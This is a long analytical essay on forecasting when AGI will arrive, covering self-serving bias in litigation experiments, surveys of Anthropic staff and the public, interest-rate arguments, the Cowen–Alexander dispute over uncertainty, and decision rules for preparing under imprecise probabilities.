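Surveys of forecasters can't easily show that a stake caused a belief, because people choose their own jobs and investments. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues avoided this problem by assigning stakes at random. In the real Texas case they used, a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony, one as the plaintiff and one as the defendant, and each knew that the other had read the same pages. Each then guessed how much a judge had awarded, which was $30,560.

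*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure of the 1995 version. Participants earned a bonus for guessing within $5,000 of the judge's award. The judge had already ruled, so nobody could gain by guessing high or low. Yet *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998) reports that across these experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

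In the 1995 version, some participants learned their role before reading the testimony, and others learned it afterwards, just before they negotiated. The gap was much smaller among those who read first. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Participants who already know they are the plaintiff probably notice and remember more of the passages that help their side, then guess honestly from what they remember. For AI forecasts, this suggests that someone who studied the evidence and formed a view before joining an AI company has less reason to distrust that view than someone who studied it as an employee.

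*Creating Convergence* tested a remedy on 98 business students, who negotiated in pairs. Half of the pairs read a note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took.

| | No list | Each side lists its own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
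| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is small enough to be chance. Some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, but the effect is large, and earlier studies had reduced overconfidence in a similar way. Telling people about the bias did not reduce it. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune. A forecaster with shares in an AI company can therefore go beyond disclosing them and write down the strongest reasons for a later date before choosing their own date.

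Personal stakes can bias professionals too. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, describes psychological experts who gave criminal defendants higher risk scores if they believed the prosecution had hired them than if they believed the defence had. In another study it cites, law students randomly assigned a side in mock appeals came to think that the evidence and the moral case strongly supported that side. No money was involved, so being on a side may be enough to bias judgment. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football match between their universities and counted the fouls. Each team's supporters saw fewer fouls by their own team than the opposing supporters did.

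### Wanting something without arguing for it

When psychologists removed the testimony and the two sides and left only the desire for an outcome, the effect nearly vanished. In 1995 Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu promised people money if a particular event happened, then asked them how probable it was. Their paper, "The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect", reported that the money made hardly any difference to the estimates.

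The researchers looked for wishful thinking again in forecasts of World Cup football matches. Participants who would earn money if a certain team won its next match thought that team more likely to win than participants who would earn money if it lost. The payment probably had this effect by drawing attention to the team. In a follow-up, the researchers offered no money and merely said that one of the teams was "of special interest", and this raised estimates for that team by about as much. Employees of AI companies spend much of their time thinking about AI, which could affect their forecasts in the same way even if they don't want a particular answer.

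In 2007, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed research on whether wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely. They found a solid effect in one kind of experiment, where people guess which card will come next and tend to name the one that pays. But a wrong guess carries no penalty, and someone with no other basis for choosing may as well name the card they want. The evidence that desire raises the probabilities people state was weak and mixed.

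These findings are consistent with the litigants' results. Wanting an outcome seems to affect forecasts little when the evidence is simple, such as a deck of cards with known proportions, and more when the evidence is 27 pages of mixed testimony and the person has a case to make. Forecasting AGI is much more like the lawsuit, since a forecaster can always find a benchmark or a failed demonstration that supports their side.

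### Anthropic's staff and the public

People who work at AI companies have a strong personal stake in AI and know a great deal about it, which makes their forecasts hard to judge. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. Staff who own shares have a reason to hope that AI keeps improving quickly, but they also see how the company's models perform before anyone else does.

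In August 2026 the company asked its staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults and adds that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now.

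That agreement suggests the staff weren't simply exaggerating everything about AI, since they should then have exaggerated its present abilities too. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. When the researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. This is encouraging because researchers can measure time saved today, but it also calls for caution because programmers at Anthropic have reported far larger speed-ups than METR measured in its study of programmers.

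Insiders elsewhere are also more hopeful than the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that 73% of AI experts are positive about AI's effect on jobs, against 23% of the US public. For medical care, the figures are 84% and 44%. These are opinions about AI's benefits, not dates, but they make it unlikely that the gap is peculiar to one company.

The gap in dates has at least three possible causes. The first is selection, since people who expect little from AI rarely apply to Anthropic. The second is private evidence. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that the same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools. Employees who see this every day have evidence that the public lacks. The third is incentives, including the company's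 share price and the wish to believe that one's work matters.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | New staff expect fast progress on their first day | Poll applicants, including those the company turns down |
| Private evidence | Staff who use unreleased models expect more than colleagues who don't, and outsiders catch up after the release | Compare teams with different access, and poll outsiders again later |
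| Incentives | Expectations rise with the value of a person's shares | Compare people in similar jobs who joined before and after a jump in the share price |

The Anthropic surveys compared two groups at one time, so they can't show why the groups' forecasts differ. Following new employees through their first year would help most. If their forecasts are already early when they arrive and don't change, the gap comes from who joins the company. If their forecasts move earlier during the year, the cause could be either what they see at work or the influence of their coworkers. To distinguish between those two, researchers would need to know which employees had access to which models.

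Scoring insiders' forecasts would also help show whether they reflect private evidence or incentives. Private evidence should make the forecasts more accurate, while incentives should make them miss consistently in the same direction. Company leaders have recently been slightly too optimistic, but most other people were too cautious over the same months, so the record fits a mixture of both. Mathematical results since August also seem to support the staff's forecasts, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and a proof may not be what the respondents had in mind.

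### Interest and evidence

A forecaster's motive is a reason to check the evidence for a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Critics often dismiss an early date because the person who gave it sells AI, and enthusiasts dismiss a late one because it came from a professor whose own methods lost out. A drug company has a motive to say that its new drug works, so regulators ask for the trial data rather than assume the drug is useless.

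A motive to make a claim weakens the claim as evidence because it lowers the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the person is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose an independent expert would say "AGI is near" 80% of the time if it were near and 20% of the time if it were not. The statement multiplies the odds by 4, which raises a 20% credence to 50%. If a company head would say it 95% of the time if AGI were near and 70% of the time if it were not, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.4, and the credence goes from 20% to about 25%. If the company head would say it regardless, the statement is not evidence that AGI is near or that it is far off.

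A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. If the same company head said that AGI was not near, the credence would fall from 20% to about 4%. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and presumably gains from excitement about AI, yet he puts full automation in 2040. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let people in his position keep their shares. A wish for money therefore doesn't explain his early dates well, but his reputation for early dates now gives him a stake in them.

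Readers don't need to discount a company's forecast for its author's motives once somebody has repeated the calculation using published data and methods. Those motives matter most when the evidence stays inside the company, as with much of what METR saw at Anthropic and had to redact.

### A bet nobody can collect

Economists often say that people should back their forecasts with money, because they then lose money for wishful thinking and empty talk. This works for milestones that leave everyone alive and able to pay, such as a robot folding laundry by the end of 2027. A bet on human extinction can't work in the usual way, because the person who predicted it couldn't collect the winnings.

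Someone who bets that AI will end the world can't collect the winnings afterward, so one solution is to pay them in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky could spend right away. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

The bet is a loan in which the debt doubles in 13 years, an interest rate of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2%, he would have owed $129 in 2030 instead of $200. The cheaper loan would be better for him however likely he thinks the end of the world is, because he would repay neither loan if the world ended. Accepting the bet therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks that is, and a person may accept such a small bet for the publicity. Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to have the money in 2030. Some economists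 have looked for evidence of people's beliefs about the end of the world in the larger loans that millions of people make every day.

### What interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the argument in an online post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People generally prefer to spread their spending over their lives. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead in twenty years has little reason to save either. If many people believed one or the other, few would lend and many would want to borrow, and the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, would have to rise. In its simplest form,

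r ≈ ρ + δ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the rate is about 3%. The paper defines transformative AI as technology that either causes world growth above 30% a year or kills everyone. Growth of 30% would bring the rate to about 31%.

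Researchers tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. Share prices are a much worse guide, because a boom would raise both company profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, and a growing fear of extinction would lower share prices.

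When Chow and colleagues published their post, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. The first option appeals to anyone who thinks that prices combine the knowledge of thousands of well-informed people. Each of those people would lose money by letting hope or fear distort their judgment.

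However, a low rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, the values above stay the same, and there might be 30% growth in the last ten of those years.

| Investors' chance of the boom | Yearly real rate on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

The payment from a 30-year bond will be worth very little to its owner if an economic boom comes, but as much as ever if it doesn't. A 10% chance of the boom therefore lowers the bond's price by about 9%, which adds only a third of a percentage point to the yearly rate over 30 years. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years has almost the same effect. Ageing populations and government borrowing can easily move rates by more. Low rates are good evidence that investors did not confidently expect a boom, but they don't show whether investors gave it a 10%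 chance or had never thought about it.

Economists also dispute the direction of the effect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that it depends on the kind of economic growth. An extra dollar matters less to people in the future if growth means more of the same goods, but it might matter more if growth brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years of life. People who expected such goods would save for them. The people in Maes's talk would be an extreme case.

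*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds another reason to save, since wealth held before transformative AI arrives could determine a household's position afterward. In its model, people compete to accumulate wealth and accept lower returns on productive capital, but interest rates still rise well before any breakthrough. The size of the rise depends on how people expect the gains from AI to be divided, which nobody knows.

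Markets also correct a mistake only if somebody can profit from it. A trader who expects AGI soon could borrow at a low fixed rate for thirty years, or bet that bond prices will fall. Either trade works if other investors come to agree while money still matters. If they change their minds a week before the world ends, the trader has paid the costs for years and has only a week to use the profit. Commenters on *AGI and the EMH*, a forum version of the original post, disagreed about whether anyone could exploit low rates. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect the available information.) If nobody can exploit them, low rates are weak evidence of what the best-informed people think.

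A newer approach is to study how interest rates change when AI news arrives, rather than how high they are. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell and stayed lower for weeks, mainly after releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, according to a crowdsourced forecast.

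Chow and colleagues' argument implies that good news about AI should have raised interest rates, but rates fell. In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi used a similar model to interpret the falls as a sign that investors expected slower growth or had become less worried about extremes such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Either would be an odd reaction to impressive new AI models. Workers who fear for their wages might also save more, which would lower rates in a way the simple formula leaves out. The 2026 version draws the looser conclusion that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

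*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that interest rates move in opposite directions after companies release models that anyone can download and after they release closed ones. The direction a researcher finds may therefore depend on which models they count, and an average over both could hide much of the reaction. Investors seem to respond to AI news, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to infer a date from their response.

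## What follows from not knowing

Neither experts nor markets have produced a reliable date for the singularity, but people still have to decide what to believe about it and whether to prepare. Some find the lack of a date reassuring because earlier technologies mostly turned out well even though nobody foresaw their effects. Others find it alarming because nobody can show that the machines would be safe. Both groups draw conclusions about what will happen from what people don't know, so both need a further premise.

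### "Nobody can predict this, so it will probably be fine"

The best-known dispute about the reassuring argument began in March 2023 with a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, later reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Cowen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody who saw the first printing presses or the first use of fossil fuels foresaw their long-term effects.
2. Nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects either, so every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction.
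3. Refusing AI would not preserve the present, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway.
4. Fire and printing did a lot of harm but were worth having, and AI offers large benefits too. If America waits, China may build it first.
5. Therefore people should go ahead.

Cowen calls the attitude in the second step "radical agnosticism". He supports AI safety research and has funded some. He also warns that a disaster is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt, so people who argue about the future for long enough may talk themselves into pessimism.

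Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He reduced the argument to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine, and called this the safe uncertainty fallacy. He then looked for a better version of the argument and tested his attempts on an imaginary alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth.

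One attempt relied on base rates. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill everyone, so AI probably won't either. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and Alexander could choose a different one for AI. About a dozen times in human evolution, he says, a more intelligent species has replaced the one it came from, which gives a base rate of about 100%. (His comparison is loose too, since none of those species built its successor on purpose.)

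Another attempt to estimate the danger treated extinction as one possibility among many. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium. Someone who lists 99 harmless possibilities and one deadly one could put the danger at 1%, but adding harmless possibilities to the list doesn't make the ship safer.

The last attempt assumed that a danger has no chance of happening until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread that way. He himself estimated a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction.

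Cowen called the reply "a gross misrepresentation". *AI 6 Agents of Change*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cowen's complaint that Alexander had ignored China, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and the point that AI is coming anyway. Cowen added that people may not be able to make AI safer until they have seen more of it. He is right that the two-step version is not his argument. His conclusion is about what to do, and it depends heavily on the claim that the present state of affairs can't last. People can sensibly leave a situation that can't last without knowing that the alternative is safe, as passengers on a sinking ship do when they get into a lifeboat.

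Alexander answered that whether AI is dangerous and whether anyone can stop it are separate questions. If China keeps burning coal, climate change will be harder to prevent, but that doesn't make it harmless or justify giving up.

Even in Cowen's full version, the second step doesn't work. Many different scenarios could end in extinction. If 20 of 100 equally likely scenarios do, each scenario has a 1% chance, but extinction has a 20% chance. Cowen also expects the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad", which is itself a long-term forecast. He could defend it by citing the record of earlier technologies, but then he would have to show that AI is comparable to printing and fire.

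Some predictions about a new technology require much less foresight than others. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out that an engineer can warn that a particular nuclear plant might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect civilisation.

### "Nobody can show it is safe, so disaster is the default"

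The alarming argument has a similar gap:

1. Nobody can show that machines much more intelligent than people would be safe.
2. If nobody can show that something is safe, it will probably end in disaster.
3. Therefore such machines will probably end in disaster.

The second step is false as a general rule. In 1825 nobody could have proved that railways would be safe for society, and they didn't destroy it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of dispute "null hypothesis football", because each side assumes its own answer until the other disproves it.

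People who expect disaster usually have a reason other than uncertainty about the future. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* quotes Mowshowitz's 2017 statement that the default outcome is for AGI to wipe out everything of value "if we do not work hard and carefully now on AGI safety". Defending that conditional claim takes an argument about what such machines would do, and the argument may be wrong. One example is that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources that people need.

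A weaker version of the second step makes more sense. Regulators require a company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. They can still believe that many of the drugs they reject are harmless, because the rule governs who may act and doesn't depend on harm being probable. A similar rule for AI could be sensible if a mistake would do far more harm than a delay. But supporters would have to estimate both harms and answer Cowen's doubt that countries would agree to enforce the rule.

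### Dividing the possibilities equally

Someone who rejects both arguments might try to be neutral by giving every possibility the same probability. This is the principle of indifference, which Laplace's rule applies to an unknown chance of success. Alexander uses it when he says that a person who knows nothing about "bloxors" or "greeblic" should give a 50% probability that bloxors are greeblic.

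The principle can't settle the question about AI because the answer depends on how people divide the possibilities. With two outcomes, survival and extinction, each gets 50%. If someone splits survival into 99 kinds of future, extinction gets 1%, and if they also split extinction into 99 kinds, extinction goes back to 50%. Survey respondents do something similar when the wording of a question changes how many possibilities they have in mind. Alexander objected to equal shares in the starship example because the scenarios need not be equally specific or equally likely, but the same objection applies to his 50% for bloxors.

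Giving every unknown statement a probability of 50% also leads to strange results. Suppose a person who knows nothing about bloxors gives a 50% chance that they are greeblic, a 50% chance that they are "trulbic" and a 50% chance that they are both. Those answers are consistent only if being greeblic and being trulbic always go together, so the person would have to be certain of a connection between two meaningless words despite having no information about either.

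Two people can both claim to favour no date for AGI and still give very different probabilities that it will arrive in the next decade. Suppose they know only that it will arrive within the next 100 years. If one of them treats each year as equally likely, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 10%. The other, unsure whether the wait is a matter of years or decades, might think that 1 to 10 years is as likely as 10 to 100, which makes the chance 50%.

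Giving each outcome the same probability works for a die because its faces are physically alike, but nobody has found a comparable symmetry among the possible futures of AI. Alexander is right that uncertainty alone doesn't justify an estimate far from 50%, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 50% either.

### The burden of proof

People often respond to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that such a wild claim needs extremely good evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to make this reaction precise. He suggested that people call a claim wild when some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good arguments that a startup will be the next Google, but almost none of the huge number of startups become Google. This gives the founder's claim a low starting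 probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome it.

Karnofsky wanted to defend a forecast that AI able to automate scientific research had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. He also gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity lasts 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, a randomly chosen century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important.

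He replied that this century is not a random one. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. If there is a 10% chance that people will found a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. Raising that to his estimate of 15% requires evidence about 176 times as likely if this century is decisive as if it is not.

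Ordinary evidence can be much stronger than that. People believe a newspaper that prints the winning lottery number, even though that number had perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of coming up. They believe it because the newspaper rarely prints a wrong number. Arguments that a cause is hugely important have a worse record, as Karnofsky acknowledges, since many people have made them and most must have been wrong.

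He also warns against any reasoning that would lead people in the most important century to conclude that they didn't live in it. Always answering "no" would be right in every century but one, but the mistake would come when the answer mattered most. It is therefore reasonable to ask for evidence when the prior is low, but not to refuse to look at it.

In April 2023, Cowen later asked on Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. He thought that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model how it would happen. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that researchers had published too few formal papers, and said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for the risk. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. He wanted to show that the danger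 was a credible hypothesis, and thought that most people who accepted this would want more research, whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

Ngo's standard is enough to justify research, which is fairly cheap and can change people's minds, but not a ban on new models. A ban costs much more, and whether it is worthwhile may depend heavily on where the risk lies between 10% and 90%.

### Whether to state a probability

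The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use percentage estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good track record. Insurers have records of past car accidents. Researchers have counted thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Nobody has comparable records or theory for extinction caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as guesses.

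The guesses also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most of the participants' written reasons were speculation of the kind anyone might offer. They argue that a government must justify restrictions on people's freedom, such as a ban on open AI models, to the people affected, and that a guess is not an adequate justification.

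They also think track records can't help with very small probabilities. In their example, forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. If each forecasts different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F gets the better logarithmic score.

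That number is so large partly because of how the test works. If F and G forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough. Researchers could run such a test on floods, accidents and rare diseases, but it wouldn't show whether skill at forecasting them carries over to AI, which is the harder problem.

Estimates of when AGI will arrive have a better basis than estimates of the probability of extinction, because forecasters have trends to work from and can learn within months from nearer milestones whether they are too optimistic. Both kinds of estimate are open to the objection that there is no comparable past case.

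In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends assigning probabilities even to rare and distant events. Hickman argues that stated probabilities let people see who consistently predicts AI progress well, and that they can complement scenario planning.

Another reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. If a safety measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it pays for itself on average when the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

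The example works because everything except the probability is certain. A real government might reject the measure because it doubts the measure would work, or because it agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what it owes its citizens. Its decision would then reveal much less about the probability it assigns. Even in the simple case, the decision only shows whether the government puts the probability above or below 0.1%, because the government doesn't need a more precise number to decide.

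Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. Limiting governments to policies that help even if the risk is negligible also excludes policies that would be worthwhile only if the risk is large.

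### Ranges of probability

An imprecise credence is a middle position between giving a single probability and giving none. Someone might say that the chance of AGI by 2040 is between 10% and 90%, meaning that no figure in that range fits the evidence better than the others. Holding this view is different from giving every figure in the range equal weight, which would average out to 50%.

A range of probabilities is an honest way to describe vague beliefs, but it can lead to bad decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga published an example in 2010 that also works for AGI. One bet loses $10 if AGI arrives by 2040 and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if the chance of AGI by 2040 is 90%, the first bet loses $7.50 on average, and if it is 10%, the second does. A person whose range runs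 from 10% to 90%, and who judges each bet by the figure least favorable to it, will turn down both when they are offered one at a time and miss the $5.

More evidence can widen a range or leave it unchanged. Suppose someone puts the probability that AGI is near at 5% to 40%, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far off. Their range becomes 17% to 73%. Someone whose range includes every figure between 0 and 100% will still have that range after any finite amount of evidence of this kind. Choosing the end points is also a problem, because picking 5% rather than 3% is as arbitrary as picking a single number.

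When people average their uncertainty into one figure, the result depends mostly on the highest estimates, as it does with averages of survey answers. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The average is usually the right figure for a single decision, but it is better to report the range as well.

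### Preparing or waiting

A decision may not require a date or a precise probability. Suppose a government can prepare for AGI now or wait, and the losses, in any unit, are as follows.

| | AGI comes early | AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 40 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

Preparation costs something even if AGI comes late, and if it comes early, preparation prevents only part of the damage. If p is the probability that AGI comes early, the average cost of preparing is 40p + 10(1 − p), and the average cost of waiting is 100p. Preparing is cheaper when

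10 + 30p < 100p, which means p > 1/7

The government should therefore prepare if the chance of early arrival is above about 14%. Someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% disagree a lot about AI, but both should choose to prepare. A range of 20% to 60% is also precise enough to decide, but a range of 5% to 40% isn't, because it includes values on both sides of 14%.

A government that won't use probabilities can look at regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. If AGI comes early, the regret is 0 for preparing and 60 for waiting. If it comes late, the regret is 10 for preparing and 0 for waiting. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 10 for preparing and 60 for waiting, so a government following the rule would prepare.

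The rule would favour preparing even if early arrival had a one-in-a-million chance. With two options and two outcomes, it always leads to the same choice as giving each outcome a 50% chance, so avoiding probabilities doesn't remove the need for judgement.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option the rule selects. Suppose the government could scrap its existing safeguards, which would save 55 if AGI came late but cost 200 if it came early. Because the best result in the late case is now a saving of 55, the regret in that case rises to 65 for preparing and 55 for waiting. The largest regret across both cases is 65 for preparing, 60 for waiting and 160 for scrapping the safeguards. The rule now selects waiting, which has the smallest of these regrets, even though the costs of preparing and waiting haven't changed.

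The figures in the table matter as much as the probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from preparing too much is easy to underestimate because it is spread out and hard to measure. For example, safety rules could protect large companies from smaller rivals or stop research that nobody will know they missed. If the figure for preparing for an AGI that comes late were 40 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 14% to 40%.

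Governments can also watch for a warning sign and prepare only if they see it. Suppose watching costs 2, there are no false alarms, and the sign has a 50% chance of appearing in time if AGI comes early. Watching is then the cheapest choice when the chance of early arrival is between about 7% and 20%. Above 20%, it is better to prepare at once. If the sign has a 90% chance of appearing in time, that limit rises to 50%, but if it never appears in time, watching is a waste of money. Yudkowsky's argument that there may be no fire alarm for AGI is therefore an argument for preparing earlier.

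### Planning for early and late dates

Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that people should plan for a broad range of dates, because well-informed experts keep disagreeing and nobody has good grounds for dismissing most of their views. He expects policymakers to make two mistakes. Some will pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait for more certainty, although it may not come until AGI is almost here and only crude responses are left.

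Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting the possibility of a late one. By 2035, different companies could be in the lead, China could have a much stronger chip industry, and there could be mass unemployment, so plans that depend on today's politicians may be useless. A later arrival would also leave time for projects that are slow to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

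The expected value of a project that pays off only if it finishes before AI transforms the world is

value if finished in time × (1 − F(T))

where F(T) is the probability that the transformation comes before the project pays off. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its value, and it is still the better choice if the best short project is worth only half as much. Under the forecast by Kokotajlo that Ord reproduces, human-level AI has a 63% chance of arriving by the end of the next presidential term, so a project that takes that long keeps only 37%. Ord adds that few people work on AI safety now compared with how many probably will later, which makes immediate work more valuable.

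Hardly any result would count against a very broad forecast. If AGI arrived in 2032 or 2090, Ord could fairly say that he had allowed for it. A forecast this broad is acceptable for choosing a mix of projects, but it gives other people little chance to find out whether his probabilities are any good.

Sarma and colleagues give similar advice to governments in their review for RAND. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts as scenarios in the same way. They recommend starting with investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do even before companies release them, while help for workers can wait for actual job losses, as long as governments have set up the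 programmes beforehand.

They also recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI that completes multi-week software projects without help, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. The first could come soon, since recent models already complete tasks of about a working week in METR's tests. But they warn against treating these triggers as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable and none of them changed policy dramatically.

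That record could equally support automatic responses. If officials only have to reconsider, they can explain away each new result, as Yudkowsky fears. A fixed response is also risky, because someone may have chosen the wrong threshold years earlier. A compromise would be to require a specific action when a trigger occurs, such as publishing a new assessment within 60 days, but leave the policy open.

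Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The review still repeats at least one old error, Armstrong and Sotala's claim about experts and non-experts, although Grace had pointed out ten years earlier that it came from a misread column. This is a reason to check the review's facts against the original papers. Its advice needs less checking, since readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

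### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues explain that predictions of early dates attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while predictions of late dates may reduce investment. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace.

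Warnings about AI can also affect when AGI arrives. Marginal Revolution quotes a remark from the forum LessWrong that people worried about AI played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so probably affected when AGI would arrive. Tyler Cowen calls such people "the greatest accelerationists". He also expects their warnings to give national-security officials more influence over AI, which the people giving the warnings may not want.

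A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 30% if nobody gives a warning, and that every percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the risk by half a point. In percentage points,

actual risk = 30 − (published forecast / 2)

If a risk starts at 30% and publishing a forecast lowers it by half the forecast figure, a forecaster who publishes 30% lowers the risk to 15% and will look like an alarmist. The only accurate forecast is 20%, which lowers the risk by 10 points to 20%. Forecasts of dates can have the opposite effect. If the chance of AGI by 2030 is 20% plus half of whatever forecasters announce, announcing 20% raises it to 30%, and the only accurate forecast is 40%.

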